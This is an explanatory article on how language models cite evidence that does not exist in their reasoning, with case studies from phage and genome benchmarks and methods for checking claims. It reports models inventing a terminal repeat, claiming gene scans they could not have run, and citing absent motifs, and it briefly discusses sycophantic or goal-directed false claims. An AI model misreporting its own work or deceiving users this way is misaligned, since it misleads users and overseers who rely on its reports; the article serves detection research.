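# Fabricated evidence in the reasoning of language models and how it is detected

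## What fabricated evidence is and what it can be checked against

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often write out their working before they give an answer, and that working sometimes cites evidence that does not exist. *PhageBench* (Hou, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the raw DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. One question was how much of a complete genome a given fragment contained. Google's Gemini-3-flash answered that the genome was complete, and one reason it gave was that the same sequence appeared at both ends of the fragment. The fragment has no such repeat, which a reader can confirm without knowing any biology by comparing the first stretch of letters with the last.

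A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, as working or as justification. A structural claim is a statement in the trace that the input has a certain part, pattern or arrangement, such as a repeat in a sequence, a ring in a molecule or a link between two points in a network. Fabricated evidence is a false claim about the input, or about a record, that supports an answer. The claim about the matching ends was both a structural claim and fabricated evidence. A model can also fabricate evidence that isn't structural, such as a test run that never took place, and that claim has to be checked against a record of what happened.

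Fabricated evidence is a mismatch between a step in a reasoning trace and something a checker can inspect. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates groundedness, which is whether a step is true according to the material the model received, from validity, which is whether the step is free of inference errors. Fabricated evidence is a failure of groundedness. The paper's example is the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the prompt gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If the prompt doesn't give the year, but earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, the statement is an arithmetic error, which is a failure of validity and not fabricated evidence.

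### The trace and the summary of the trace

The reasoning shown to a user may not be the text the model wrote. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, the visible "thinking" of its Claude models is always a summary written by a different model, and the newer models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe much the same arrangement for their hosted models, in which the company keeps the full reasoning and outsiders can request a summary. Such a summary is called a thought summary. However, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that return the raw text. Anyone can also read the raw reasoning of the gpt-oss models, whose weights are published, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

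A false claim in a thought summary may therefore come from the model or from the summariser, which can introduce errors while condensing. The summariser can also leave out false claims that the model made. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check them against the original reasoning. The passages of Gemini-3-flash's thinking that Hou and colleagues examined are probably summaries too, since Google returns nothing else. Hou and colleagues also required one to three sentences of analysis with each answer, and that text comes directly from the model.

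This matters much more to somebody who wants to know how the model arrived at an answer than to somebody deciding whether to trust the answer, because the claim is false either way.

### Hallucination, confabulation and intent

Most researchers would call the matching ends a "hallucination". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that looks coherent and plausible but conflicts with the input, the context or the facts. This definition covers a wrong date in a biography as well as an invented repeat. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some authors restrict the word to output that the source does not support, while the more common definition also includes nonsense. Fabricated evidence is a narrower category, in which the false claim is used as a reason for something.

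Some writers prefer "confabulation", a term from psychiatry. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) quotes the clinical description "honest lying", which means having a false memory and believing it. *Confabulation* (2024) gives three reasons to prefer the term. First, "hallucination" suggests that a model has sensory experiences. Second, "confabulation" is more neutral and better signals a lack of malice. Third, it need not imply an illness, since healthy people often confabulate to some degree when they reconstruct everyday memories. Usage is not settled. Many papers treat the words as synonyms, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for wrong outputs that persist however the model is run. It uses "semantic illusions" for cases where the model has the relevant information but still answers wrongly, much as people who know the story of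 Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

Neither word implies an intent to deceive. "Fabricated" describes how a claim relates to the input and leaves open how the claim came about. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, show why these two questions need separate treatment. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack the information and have completed a familiar pattern. It may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns reward. Or it may be pursuing some objective that the user's false belief would serve. The output is identical in all three cases. Shi and colleagues put hallucination at the low end of a scale of goal-directedness, where nothing indicates that the model selected the false output to advance an aim.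 They hold that only further evidence, such as a change in behaviour when the incentives change, could move a case up the scale.

### Three questions about a claim

A claim in a model's reasoning raises three separate questions: whether it is true of the input, whether it influenced the answer, and whether the answer is right. People often confuse these, usually by taking a right answer as a sign that the reasons were good, or a false reason as a sign that the answer is wrong. A simple example shows how they differ. A prompt lists three roads, from Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Dale, and asks whether one can drive from Ash to Dale. The correct answer is yes.

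| Claim in the trace | True of the map? | Model's answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads run from Birch to Cedar and from Cedar to Dale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A road runs from Birch to Dale | No | Yes | Yes |
| No road runs directly from Ash to Dale | Yes | No | No |
| No road leads into Dale | No | No | No |

The table has no column for influence because readers can't determine it from the text alone. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In the trace with the invented road from Birch to Dale, a tester would alter that sentence to deny the road and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes to "no", it depended on the invented road. If it stays "yes", the road may have had no effect, and the model may have been going to answer "yes" before it wrote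 anything, perhaps because most puzzles of this kind do have a route. Each row of the table can occur with or without influence, which makes eight combinations, including a right answer with false evidence that the model never used.

An unchanged answer after the edit does not prove that the invented road had no effect the first time, because the model could now find the real route through Cedar and answer "yes" that way. Wang and colleagues report a related objection from other researchers, that deleting a step from the text leaves the underlying knowledge in the model's parameters, so the model may be able to rebuild the step. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful traces, assumes that nobody can directly observe whether a trace is faithful. Researchers approximate this, for instance by planting a decisive cue in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. Many outsiders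 cannot run the edit. When a developer sends an omitted block of thinking back to Anthropic, the server rebuilds the reasoning from an encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer has substituted.

This is the difference between a grounded claim and a faithful trace. A claim is grounded when the ground truth, meaning whatever the checker compares it with, supports it. A trace is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A faithful trace can contain false evidence, as it does if the invented road really did lead the model to answer "yes". A trace can also be unfaithful even though every word is true, as it is if the model was going to answer "yes" regardless and then listed the real roads. In research on text generation, "faithful" has an older sense, agreement with the source, and Wang and colleagues note that many researchers mix the two up. *Legibility is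 Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises a good deal of work suggesting that traces are often unfaithful in the newer sense, but that alone does not make any claim in them false.

Real models produce these mixed cases. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, studied four families of reasoning model on twelve chemistry tasks and found that correct answers often came with claims about structures the molecules don't have. These claims had little effect on the answers. But when the researchers altered the draft formulas that one of the models wrote in its trace, its output got worse, so one part of a trace can affect the answer even when another part does not.

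Mathematics has a similar pattern. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reach 51.8% for olympiad-level problems, although "invalid" there covers any faulty step, not only invented evidence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness at the answer step did correlate with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

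A model's answers, its claims, and the influence of those claims on its answers need separate scores, because a model could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Accuracy covers the answers. For the claims, Nwadike and colleagues define a step validity rate, the average share of steps in a trace that pass a check, and a verified solution rate, the share of traces in which every step passes. A ten-step trace with one invented step contributes 0.9 to the first average and 0 to the second, so the choice between them matters a lot for fabricated evidence. For influence, they define an intervention faithfulness rate, the share of targeted edits that change the answer in the expected way.

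### What a claim can be checked against

A model's claims and answers can be checked against, from roughly strongest to weakest, an exact computation on the input, an execution log, a label from a database, an expert's reading or another language model's verdict. These checks help determine whether a claim is true or an answer is right, but none shows by itself whether the claim influenced the answer.

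An exact computation, such as a few lines of code that compare the ends of a sequence or look up a road in a list, gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Turning a claim into a test still takes judgment. To check the claim "repeats at the ends", somebody might test whether the first *k* letters equal the last *k* letters, but they have to choose *k*. If the four letters of DNA were equally common and independent, a run of *k* letters would match by chance once in 4^*k* tries, which is once in 64 for three letters and about once in a million for ten. A checker who accepts three letters will sometimes confirm a repeat that means nothing. The computation also tests only the claim itself. Biologists often read a terminal repeat, a stretch of sequence that occurs at both ends, as a sign of a complete genome, but comparing the ends can't by itself establish whether the genome is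 complete.

Claims about what a model did, such as running a test or calling a search tool, have to be checked against an execution log rather than the input. The surrounding software keeps this log, which records each call and what it returned. Nwadike and colleagues recommend replaying tool calls as one of the better ways to verify a trace. A log can show that a call never happened only if it covers every channel the call could have gone through. Otherwise, a real call that wasn't logged looks the same as a fabricated one. A log also can't show that the tool's output was correct.

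A database label is less certain than it looks, because it may itself be an estimate. Hou and colleagues took their completeness labels from PhageScope, a database of bacterial viruses, which gets them from CheckV, a program that estimates completeness from gene content and terminal repeats. When the benchmark marks an answer wrong, the model has disagreed with CheckV's estimate. The estimate is probably more accurate than the model's answer, but it can also be wrong. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits of well-known benchmarks in which correcting the answer keys and labels changed the headline scores and even the rankings. A label is also a more direct check on a model's answer than on the evidence given for it. The label "high-quality", the grade just under "complete", implies that Gemini-3-flash answered wrongly, but it does not directly show which letters are at the two ends of the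 sequence.

Some claims need a person to check them, because no string comparison can establish whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Experts can also notice that a claim is true but irrelevant, which code generally misses. However, experts are slow and sometimes disagree. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a step stating that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as necessary to the reasoning and another as unnecessary. That question depends more on judgment than whether a sequence contains a repeat. Experts have no advantage over code in checking for repeats, since half the sequences in *PhageBench* run to roughly 30,000 letters or more, which is too long to compare by eye.

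An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, can assess almost any claim in any field at little cost, and for long traces there is often no practical alternative. Nwadike and colleagues accept judging against a rubric as a fallback where no mechanical check exists, but ask researchers to treat the result as weaker evidence. A judge can have the same fault it is meant to detect. Hou and colleagues found that models got markedly worse at estimating completeness as sequences approached 50,000 letters, and a judge of the same kind, given the same sequence, is likely to have the same difficulty comparing its ends. A judge given only the trace is even less able to detect an invented repeat, because it reads exactly like a real one.

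## A linear DNA fragment described as a complete genome

The invented repeat comes from one of the 5,600 multiple-choice questions in *PhageBench*, which Hou and colleagues released in April 2026. Each question contains a stretch of raw DNA between 500 and 50,000 letters long. The five tasks follow the order in which a biologist would work through a new sample: determining whether a sequence comes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), whether it includes any of the host bacterium's DNA, how much of the phage's genome is present, whether the phage can lie dormant inside its host, and which bacteria it infects. Phages suit this kind of test because many of their genomes are short enough to fit in a prompt. The models got the DNA and the question, but no software for searching or comparing sequences.

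The completeness task has 1,000 questions, each with the same four options: complete, high-quality, medium-quality and low-quality. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Answer only" means the model answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Completeness, answer only | Completeness, with reasoning | Average of all five tasks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.6 | 43.1 | 51.0 |
| Claude-sonnet-4.5 | not run | 35.5 | 47.9 |
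| Qwen3-max | 24.9 | 33.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 30.2 | 32.1 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-4 | 25.6 | 27.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-235b | 25.0 | 25.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | not run | 24.2 | 42.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Gemini-3-flash did best overall but came fourth on completeness, and half the models did about as well as guessing. With reasoning, Gemini-3-flash answered only 19 more questions per 1,000 correctly, which may be noise. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max much more. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the current generation.

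### Why matching ends suggest a whole genome

Sequencing machines usually read DNA in short pieces. Assembly software then joins overlapping pieces into longer stretches called contigs. A contig may be a whole genome or only part of one, and it can be hard to tell which.

When an assembled sequence has the same letters in the same order at both ends, which biologists call a direct terminal repeat, it probably covers a whole circular genome. Suppose a genome is a circle of fourteen letters, ACGTTGCAAGGCTT, with the last T joined to the first A. Software that follows overlapping reads around this circle finds no end, so it passes the join and repeats some letters before it stops. The result might be ACGTTGCAAGGCTTACGTT, a linear string that begins and ends with ACGTT. If the software had reads from only part of the genome, it would run out of them at two unrelated places, and the two ends would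 normally differ.

But a repeat is better evidence that a genome is complete than that it is circular. *CheckV assesses the quality and completeness of metagenome-assembled viral genomes* (Nayfach, Camargo and colleagues, 2020) notes that some linear genomes produce a repeat too, because the virus copies itself as a chain of genomes joined head to tail. Other linear genomes carry the same sequence at both ends. *Complete genome sequences of two Listeria phages of the genus Pecentumvirus* (Peters, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear genome of 136,234 letters, including a repeat of 3,208.

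A direct terminal repeat is fairly good evidence that a viral genome is complete. Nayfach and colleagues ran CheckV, the program behind the benchmark's completeness labels, on a large public collection of viral contigs. Of the contigs with a direct terminal repeat and a usable completeness estimate, 90.0% were estimated to be more than 90% complete, compared with 33.2% of those with inverted repeats, in which the second copy runs backwards. A real direct repeat would have been reasonable grounds for Gemini-3-flash's answer of "complete".

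### The answer and its reasons

The question, which has the identifier task3-869, contains a sequence of 29,394 letters with the label "high-quality". Gemini-3-flash answered "complete".

Hou and colleagues print six short passages of the model's reasoning for this example. In the first, the model writes that it will look for essential genes and devise a scoring system. In the second, it writes that it has started looking for terminal repeats. In the fourth, it writes that it is still looking for them and hasn't found any essential genes yet. The last two passages return to the scoring system but give no score. None of the six gives a position in the DNA sequence or quotes any of its letters.

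The short analysis that accompanies the answer is worded far more confidently. It describes the sequence as having "significant length and complexity" and many typical phage genes, naming four kinds (terminase, portal, capsid and tail). It also cites "repetitive terminal sequences" as a sign that the genome is complete.

Of these reasons, only the repeat could have separated "complete" from "high-quality", and Hou and colleagues call it a fabrication. The genes are probably there, since a nearly whole genome of an ordinary tailed phage would have them, but a model could write the same list for almost any such phage without reading the DNA. Length alone doesn't help, because Hou and colleagues put equal numbers of all four categories into every band of length so that a model couldn't guess the category from the size.

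Hou and colleagues describe the model as having claimed repeats "indicative of circularity". That is the natural reading, although the model's final analysis doesn't mention a circle and its phrase "repetitive terminal sequences" could mean repetitive stretches somewhere near each end. The earlier passages do mention a circle and refer to direct terminal repeats by name, and repetitive stretches near the ends wouldn't be a reason to call the genome complete.

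The six passages are probably a thought summary, so the jump from "no genes yet" to a full list may be partly due to what the summariser left out. But the false claim appears in the analysis, so it can't be the summariser's mistake.

Nobody edited the sentence to test whether the claim affected the answer, so its effect is unknown. The required format put the analysis before the answer, but the model could have settled on "complete" much earlier.

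### Comparing the ends

With *k*, the number of letters compared at each end, set at five, the contig from the circular genome passes and a fragment of the same length fails:

| Contig | First five letters | Last five letters | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGTTGCAAGGCTTACGTT | ACGTT | ACGTT | Yes |
| ACGTTGCAAGGCTTCAGGA | ACGTT | CAGGA | No |

A small *k* allows chance matches, and any single *k* finds only repeats of exactly that length. At *k* = 3 the first contig fails because its first three letters are ACG and its last three are GTT, even though its ends share a five-letter repeat. A proper check tries every length from some minimum upwards.

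CheckV requires a match of at least 20 letters. In random DNA, a match of that length has a probability of 1/4^20, or about 1 in 10^12. Testing every greater length as well raises this only to about 1 in 820 billion, because the probabilities 1/4^20, 1/4^21 and so on add up to 4/3 of the first one.

Real DNA is not random, so some matches of 20 letters mean very little. When Nayfach and colleagues searched public data for contigs with terminal repeats, they found 751,567 but discarded 45,448 because the repeat was trivial, such as a long run of A. They removed another 5,737 because the repeated stretch occurred more than five times in the contig, which suggests a repetitive element rather than a closed genome. Even if a model reported one of these repeats accurately, it would be poor evidence that the genome was complete.

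To check task3-869, a program looks for a second copy of the first 20 letters, AGTGAAATACCTCCCTTTTG, later in the sequence. If it finds one, it tests whether everything from that copy to the end matches the beginning of the sequence.

Hou and colleagues don't report making this comparison. They write that the sequence was a linear contig and so lacked the repeat, which is a weak argument, since a contig from a circular genome is also a linear string of letters. They print the first 66 letters of the sequence but none of the last, so a reader has to download it (accession number NC_027362.1) to compare them. The way CheckV assigns its labels is better evidence for their conclusion.

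### What the label "high-quality" means

CheckV does two separate things to a contig. It estimates completeness by comparing the contig's proteins with those of known viruses and working out how long the whole genome ought to be. The estimate is

completeness = 100 × (length of the contig) / (expected length of the genome).

A contig more than 90% complete is high-quality, one between 50% and 90% is medium-quality, and anything lower is low-quality. Nayfach and colleagues tested the method on fragments of 2,000 known genomes, after removing close relatives from the reference database, and found a median error of 2.5%.

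CheckV also looks for a sign that the genome is closed. According to its documentation, this can be a direct terminal repeat, an inverted terminal repeat, or host DNA on both sides of the viral sequence. A contig with none of these cannot be labeled "complete" and stays at "high-quality" even if its estimated completeness is 100%.

The "high-quality" label is evidence that the repeat was invented. It means CheckV estimated the sequence to be more than 90% complete. If CheckV had also found an ordinary direct repeat of 20 letters or more, it would have labeled the sequence "complete" instead, so there was almost certainly no such repeat.

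There are exceptions. One contig in the documentation has an estimated completeness of 100%, and its ends share 26,857 letters, but CheckV labels it "high-quality" rather than "complete" because the assembly software had apparently joined copies of the same genome. CheckV also treats very simple repeats as unreliable. The second exception doesn't apply to task3-869, since a repeat beginning AGTGAAATACCTCCC would not be simple.

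The same rule complicates the answer key, because a genome labelled "high-quality" may be whole. CheckV gives that label when it finds a nearly full-length sequence and no sign of closure, and some whole genomes have no such sign. *Complete genomic sequences of Propionibacterium freudenreichii phages from Swiss cheese* describes phages whose genomes have fixed ends with a 12-letter overhang on one strand, which is shorter than CheckV's minimum. CheckV's own reference database includes genomes of this sort. According to the release notes for one update, genomes added from NCBI, the US public sequence archive, had to be classed as complete by the archive but did not need a terminal repeat.

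NC_027362.1 may well be a whole genome too. It comes from RefSeq, NCBI's curated collection, where the prefix "NC_" normally marks a complete molecule. Its length and composition also fit phages of the skin bacterium *Cutibacterium acnes*. The Swiss cheese paper gives these phages an average length of 29,432 letters and a G and C content of 53.76% to 54.37%. The sequence in task3-869 has 29,394 letters, 53.96% of them G or C. If it belongs to this group, CheckV's formula would put it at about 99.9% complete. This evidence is circumstantial, because a fragment of another virus could happen to have the same length and composition.

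If the sequence is a whole genome, Gemini-3-flash gave the biologically correct answer and the benchmark marked it wrong, but the repeat is still fabricated. Hou and colleagues present the case as a fragment mistaken for a complete genome. That claim is less certain than their claim that the evidence was fabricated.

### Genes declared absent and a mistaken identity

Hou and colleagues report that Gemini-3-flash's most common errors were saying that a gene was present when it was absent, or absent when it was present, but they don't give a count. Their clearest example comes from the lifestyle task, which asks whether a phage is virulent or temperate. A virulent phage always multiplies and kills its host, while a temperate one can also insert its DNA into the host's and stay dormant. Insertion usually needs an enzyme called an integrase, so an integrase gene is strong evidence that a phage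 is temperate.

Gemini-3-flash correctly used the presence of an integrase as its main test. It then reported that repeated scans for integrase and related genes had found nothing, and concluded that the phage was virulent. But the database annotation for the sequence includes an integrase, so the reported result was wrong. It is also doubtful that the scans took place, since the model had no program to run them with.

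Showing that the phage has no integrase gene is harder than showing that it has one, because it requires searching the entire sequence with a method that can recognise an unfamiliar version of the gene. The model's reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. Even at four letters to a token, a sequence of 30,000 letters takes 7,500 tokens, so the model couldn't have written out the whole sequence while searching it. It could have searched without writing anything down, but then the trace offers no evidence that the search was thorough.

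The ground truth is firmer for another false claim of absence, from the contamination task. Hou and colleagues made the contaminated sequences themselves by joining pieces of bacterial DNA to phage genomes, so they know what the sequences contain without relying on an estimate by CheckV or anyone else. In one contig of 6,875 letters, half came from the host. Gemini-3-flash answered that the contig was clean and that it had identified no significant regions of host DNA, although it had mentioned possible host genes in its displayed reasoning shortly before.

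In the second lifestyle error, the model misidentifies the phage. Its reasoning starts with signs of a temperate phage, including a possible site where the phage's DNA could join the host's. The model then describes "a realization" that the sequence resembles PhiX174, a small, well-studied virulent phage. The reasoning becomes more certain with each passage, and it ends by calling the sequence "unequivocally" the PhiX174 genome. The final analysis repeats the identification and gives virulent as the answer, but the label is temperate.

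The length alone shows that the sequence in the question is not the PhiX174 genome. The sequence has 9,291 letters, while PhiX174 has a circular genome of 5,386, according to the NCBI record reproduced in Debian's *NC_001422.gbk* (2002). The sequence could still contain a piece of PhiX174, and a text search for stretches of that genome would show whether it does.

The label also looks right in this case. The sequence's database identifier ends in the range 2104978-2114268, which covers exactly 9,291 positions. This suggests somebody cut the phage out of a much longer sequence, presumably the chromosome of a bacterium in which it was lying dormant, as only temperate phages do.

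Hou and colleagues attribute this error to the model's stored knowledge overriding the sequence it was given. The explanation is plausible, since PhiX174 appears in many textbooks and papers, but they ran no experiment to test it.

These examples can't show how often Gemini-3-flash invents evidence. Hou and colleagues chose them by hand, all from one model, and printed the full reasoning for only five questions, plus excerpts from a sixth. Gemini-3-flash got about 679 of the 1,000 completeness questions wrong, including task3-869. Its reasoning on some of the others may contain no false claim about the sequence.

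Hou and colleagues leave a bigger gap in checking the reasons given for correct answers. They print two successes and treat the reasons in both as real observations. In one, Gemini-3-flash accurately estimated that G and C made up roughly 60–65% of a sequence; the true figure is 62.82%. In the other, the model correctly identified a phage, citing particular regulatory elements and genes for structural proteins, but Hou and colleagues report no check on whether the sequence contains them. Gemini-3-flash recognised 99.0% of real phages but only 10.0% of plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that bacteria carry, and it called the other 90% phages. Its correct answer is therefore weak evidence that it found the features it cites, since a model that so often answers "phage" will get nearly every real phage right either way.

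### Extracting the ends before comparing them

For terminal repeats, Hou and colleagues propose telling the model to copy out the two ends first and then compare them, so that the tens of thousands of letters in between don't interfere. But in their own prompt, they discouraged copying by telling models not to restate the full sequence and to quote fewer than 30 letters at a time. Gemini-3-flash could still have quoted the 20-letter repeat it reported, but they didn't ask it to.

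The claim would be much easier to check if the model copied out both ends instead of only stating that they match. A program could confirm that the copies are accurate, and any reader could see whether the ends agree.

The excerpts would have to be long enough to show the repeat, though. In the *Listeria* phage with a repeat of 3,208 letters, the second copy of the opening 20 letters begins 3,208 letters before the end. A model that compared only the first 20 letters with the last 20 would probably report, wrongly, that there was no repeat. But copying out thousands of letters brings back some of the trouble the method is meant to avoid.

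A program has no such difficulty, and Hou and colleagues also suggest giving models outside tools. In their "Extract-then-Infer" approach, software extracts the facts and the model reasons from them. A rough calculation shows how much this could help on completeness. In the collection that Nayfach and colleagues analysed, 93% of the contigs with a possible sign of closure had a direct terminal repeat. If the same is true of the "complete" sequences in *PhageBench*, and few of the others have such a repeat, a script could score about 48% by answering "complete" whenever it found one and otherwise guessing among the remaining three options. GPT-5.2, the best of the eight models, scored 43.1%.

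To go much beyond that, a model would need an estimate of how long the whole genome should be, which CheckV gets by comparing proteins with a large database. Addressing the integrase error would likewise require a program that finds and identifies genes, since comparing the ends doesn't show what lies between them. Hou and colleagues didn't test either version of their proposal, but other researchers have given models precomputed features in related tasks on DNA and proteins.

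## Invented motifs in DNA and protein sequences

Motifs are short patterns of letters that tend to go with a particular function, often because a protein recognises them. The human protein Sp1, for instance, attaches to DNA at sites that look like GGGCGG and helps to switch on nearby genes. Unlike a terminal repeat, which a checker can look for at the ends of a sequence, a motif can be anywhere. Language models often cite motifs when they explain what a piece of DNA does, and some of the motifs they cite aren't in the sequence.

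### How to test for a motif

The simplest test is to search the sequence for the motif's exact letters. DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G, so databases store only one. To search the other, a program reverses the motif, swaps each letter for its partner and looks for the result in the stored strand. GGGCGG becomes CCGCCC, and finding either one means the sequence contains the motif.

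Exact search is too strict for many real binding sites, which vary by a letter or two. Biologists therefore often use a position weight matrix, which scores every possible letter at every position of the motif. The score of a stretch of DNA is

score = sum over positions of log₂(*p* / 0.25)

where *p* is the share of known sites with that letter at that position, and 0.25 is the share to expect if all four letters are equally common. Suppose a three-letter motif is usually ACG, and at each position the usual letter occurs in 70% of known sites and each of the others in 10%. A matching letter then adds 1.49 and a mismatch subtracts 1.32, so ACG scores 4.46, ACT scores 1.65 and TTT scores −3.97. A program reports every stretch above some cut-off, so whether a motif is "present" depends partly on where somebody set the cut-off.

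Even when a motif is present, it can be weak evidence, because short motifs can occur by chance. In a random sequence of 400 letters, a six-letter motif could start at 395 places on each of the two strands, and it matches at any one of them with probability 1/4^6, or 1 in 4,096. The expected number of matches is 2 × 395 / 4,096, or about 0.19, and roughly one random sequence in six has at least one. Suppose half of all promoters (the stretches where a cell starts reading a gene) contained the motif, and one in six other sequences did. Finding it would then raise the probability that a sequence is a promoter from 50% to 75%, which is useful but far from conclusive.

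GGGCGG is even weaker evidence in DNA that is rich in G and C. If those two letters make up 60% of a sequence, the expected number of matches rises to about 0.58. A match then reflects in large part the sequence's high G and C content.

### Promoter motifs with a count of zero

*GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models from 2025 on 5,200 questions about raw DNA. Its sequences are 6 to 1,000 letters long, much shorter than those in *PhageBench*, which some of the same researchers produced. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, and the table gives its accuracy in per cent.

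| Task | Letters of DNA | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a short motif to the protein that binds it | 6–20 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Tell animals, bacteria and viruses apart | 1,000 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| Tell promoters from enhancers, which boost a gene from a distance | 400 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Find a protein's binding site in a longer stretch | 100 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| Predict chemical marks on the proteins that package the DNA | 1,000 | 57.2 | 37.8 |
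| Find splice sites, where a cell cuts its copy of a gene | 600 | 50.0 | 33.4 |
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro recognised isolated motifs well but did much worse when the same kinds of motif were within a 100-letter sequence. It seems to have learned what the motifs look like without being able to find them reliably. Such a model can name a suitable motif for a promoter even if the sequence doesn't contain it.

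Long and colleagues sorted 200 of the model's wrong answers into four groups. In 47% of them, the model relied too heavily on a familiar sequence element. One example involved an Alu element, a very common repeat in human DNA. The model applied the general rule that cells keep such repeats closed off, but this one was in an open region. In another 32%, the model relied too heavily on base composition, the proportions of the four letters. For instance, it mistook a virus for a bacterium because the sequence was high in G and C. The evidence in both examples may well be real, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

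A further 13% (26 answers) cited stretches of sequence that don't exist, and the last 8% reported biological signals in shuffled DNA. The 13% could be an undercount. The four shares add up to 100%, so each answer seems to have received only one label, and answers in the other groups could also contain invented motifs.

In Long and colleagues' example of an invented motif, Gemini 3 Pro was given a 400-letter human sequence labelled as an enhancer and answered that it was a promoter. It said the sequence had several motifs rich in G and C that resembled Sp1 sites, such as GGGCGG and CCGCCC. Neither appears in the sequence. Each is the other's counterpart on the opposite strand, so searching for both covers both strands.

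This claim was easy to disprove because the model quoted exact letters. If it had said only that the sequence contained Sp1-like sites, a checker would have needed a weight matrix and a cut-off, and might have found a weak match. The model may have misread the sequence rather than invented the motif. The printed excerpt includes GGGAGCGG, which becomes GGGCGG if the middle AG is dropped. Tokens often cover several letters, which could make such a slip more likely.

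The instructions may also have encouraged models to invent evidence, because they left models no permitted way to report finding none. Long and colleagues had rewritten the prompt after a pilot in which models often refused to answer for lack of evidence. The new prompt required one option every time, forbade hedging, and asked for one to three sentences of reasoning based on the sequence.

### What wrong answers can't show

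The 13% applies only to wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy figures imply that it got about 2,090 of the 5,200 questions wrong, and Long and colleagues didn't examine its reasoning on the roughly 3,110 it got right.

The published numbers don't show how useful invented evidence is as a warning sign of a wrong answer. If the sample of 200 is representative, about 270 of the wrong answers cite sequence that doesn't exist. If the right answers did so at the same rate, there would be about 400 of them, and an answer with an invented motif would be wrong 40% of the time, like any other answer. If only 1% of the right answers did so, an answer with an invented motif would be wrong about 90% of the time.

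Checking the right answers would be cheap whenever the model quotes letters, since a program could extract every quoted string and search for it.

### Shuffled DNA as a control

To make negative examples for questions about whether a sequence contains splice sites, Long and colleagues shuffled real DNA while preserving the count of every pair of neighbouring letters. For example, ACAGATA can become ATACAGA. Both contain AC, CA, AG, GA, AT and TA once each, but only the first contains GAT.

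Shuffled DNA makes a good control because the researchers made the sequences themselves and so know the correct answer, as with the contaminated phage sequences. The shuffled version also matches the original in its share of G and C and in how often each pair of neighbouring bases occurs. A model therefore can't tell the two apart by composition alone and has to find a longer pattern that the shuffling broke up.

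On the two-option splice questions, the six models scored between 47.6% and 54.4%, about what guessing would give. In the example that Long and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that a shuffled sequence had a strong splice motif, and that the preservation of such complex motifs showed the sequence was real and not a shuffled control. It made this error even though the prompt had mentioned that some sequences would be shuffled.

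A model can correctly report the core of a splice signal in shuffled DNA, where it means nothing. Introns, the stretches that a cell cuts out of its copy of a gene, usually begin with GT and end with AG, and a shuffle that preserves the count of each pair of adjacent letters leaves as many GTs and AGs as before. A stricter test for invention would show a model the real and shuffled versions separately and count how many of the motifs it quotes appear in the version it was shown. If it quoted equally many motifs for both versions, with equal confidence, but few of them were there, its citations would have little to do with the sequence.

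### Cited residues in proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, of twenty common kinds, so motifs in proteins are less likely to occur by chance than motifs in DNA. HExxH, a pattern found in many enzymes that use zinc, has three fixed residues (histidine, glutamate and histidine) and two that can be anything. If all twenty kinds were equally common, it would occur an average of about 0.05 times in a random protein of 400 residues.

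Claims about proteins often name positions, as in "His431 binds zinc." Anyone can check the sequence to see whether residue 431 is a histidine, but confirming that it binds zinc requires an experiment or a database annotation.

Most models from 2025 were poor at locating motifs in proteins. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes 52 multiple-choice questions about motif positions in proteins that became public after the start of 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 63.5%, GPT-5 scored 61.5%, and the other models scored below 40%. The scores cover only the answers, so they don't show how often a model supported an answer with an invented site.

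In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) checked a model's cited evidence against a reference. They adapted Qwen3-8B, an open-weights chat model, to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape and then answer questions about it. They also trained it to write some answers in a fixed order, first giving the functional residues it had found, then what those residues implied, and finally the protein's function. On 113 proteins, the residues and the function were both right for 57 and both wrong for 18. For the other 38, only one of the two was right.

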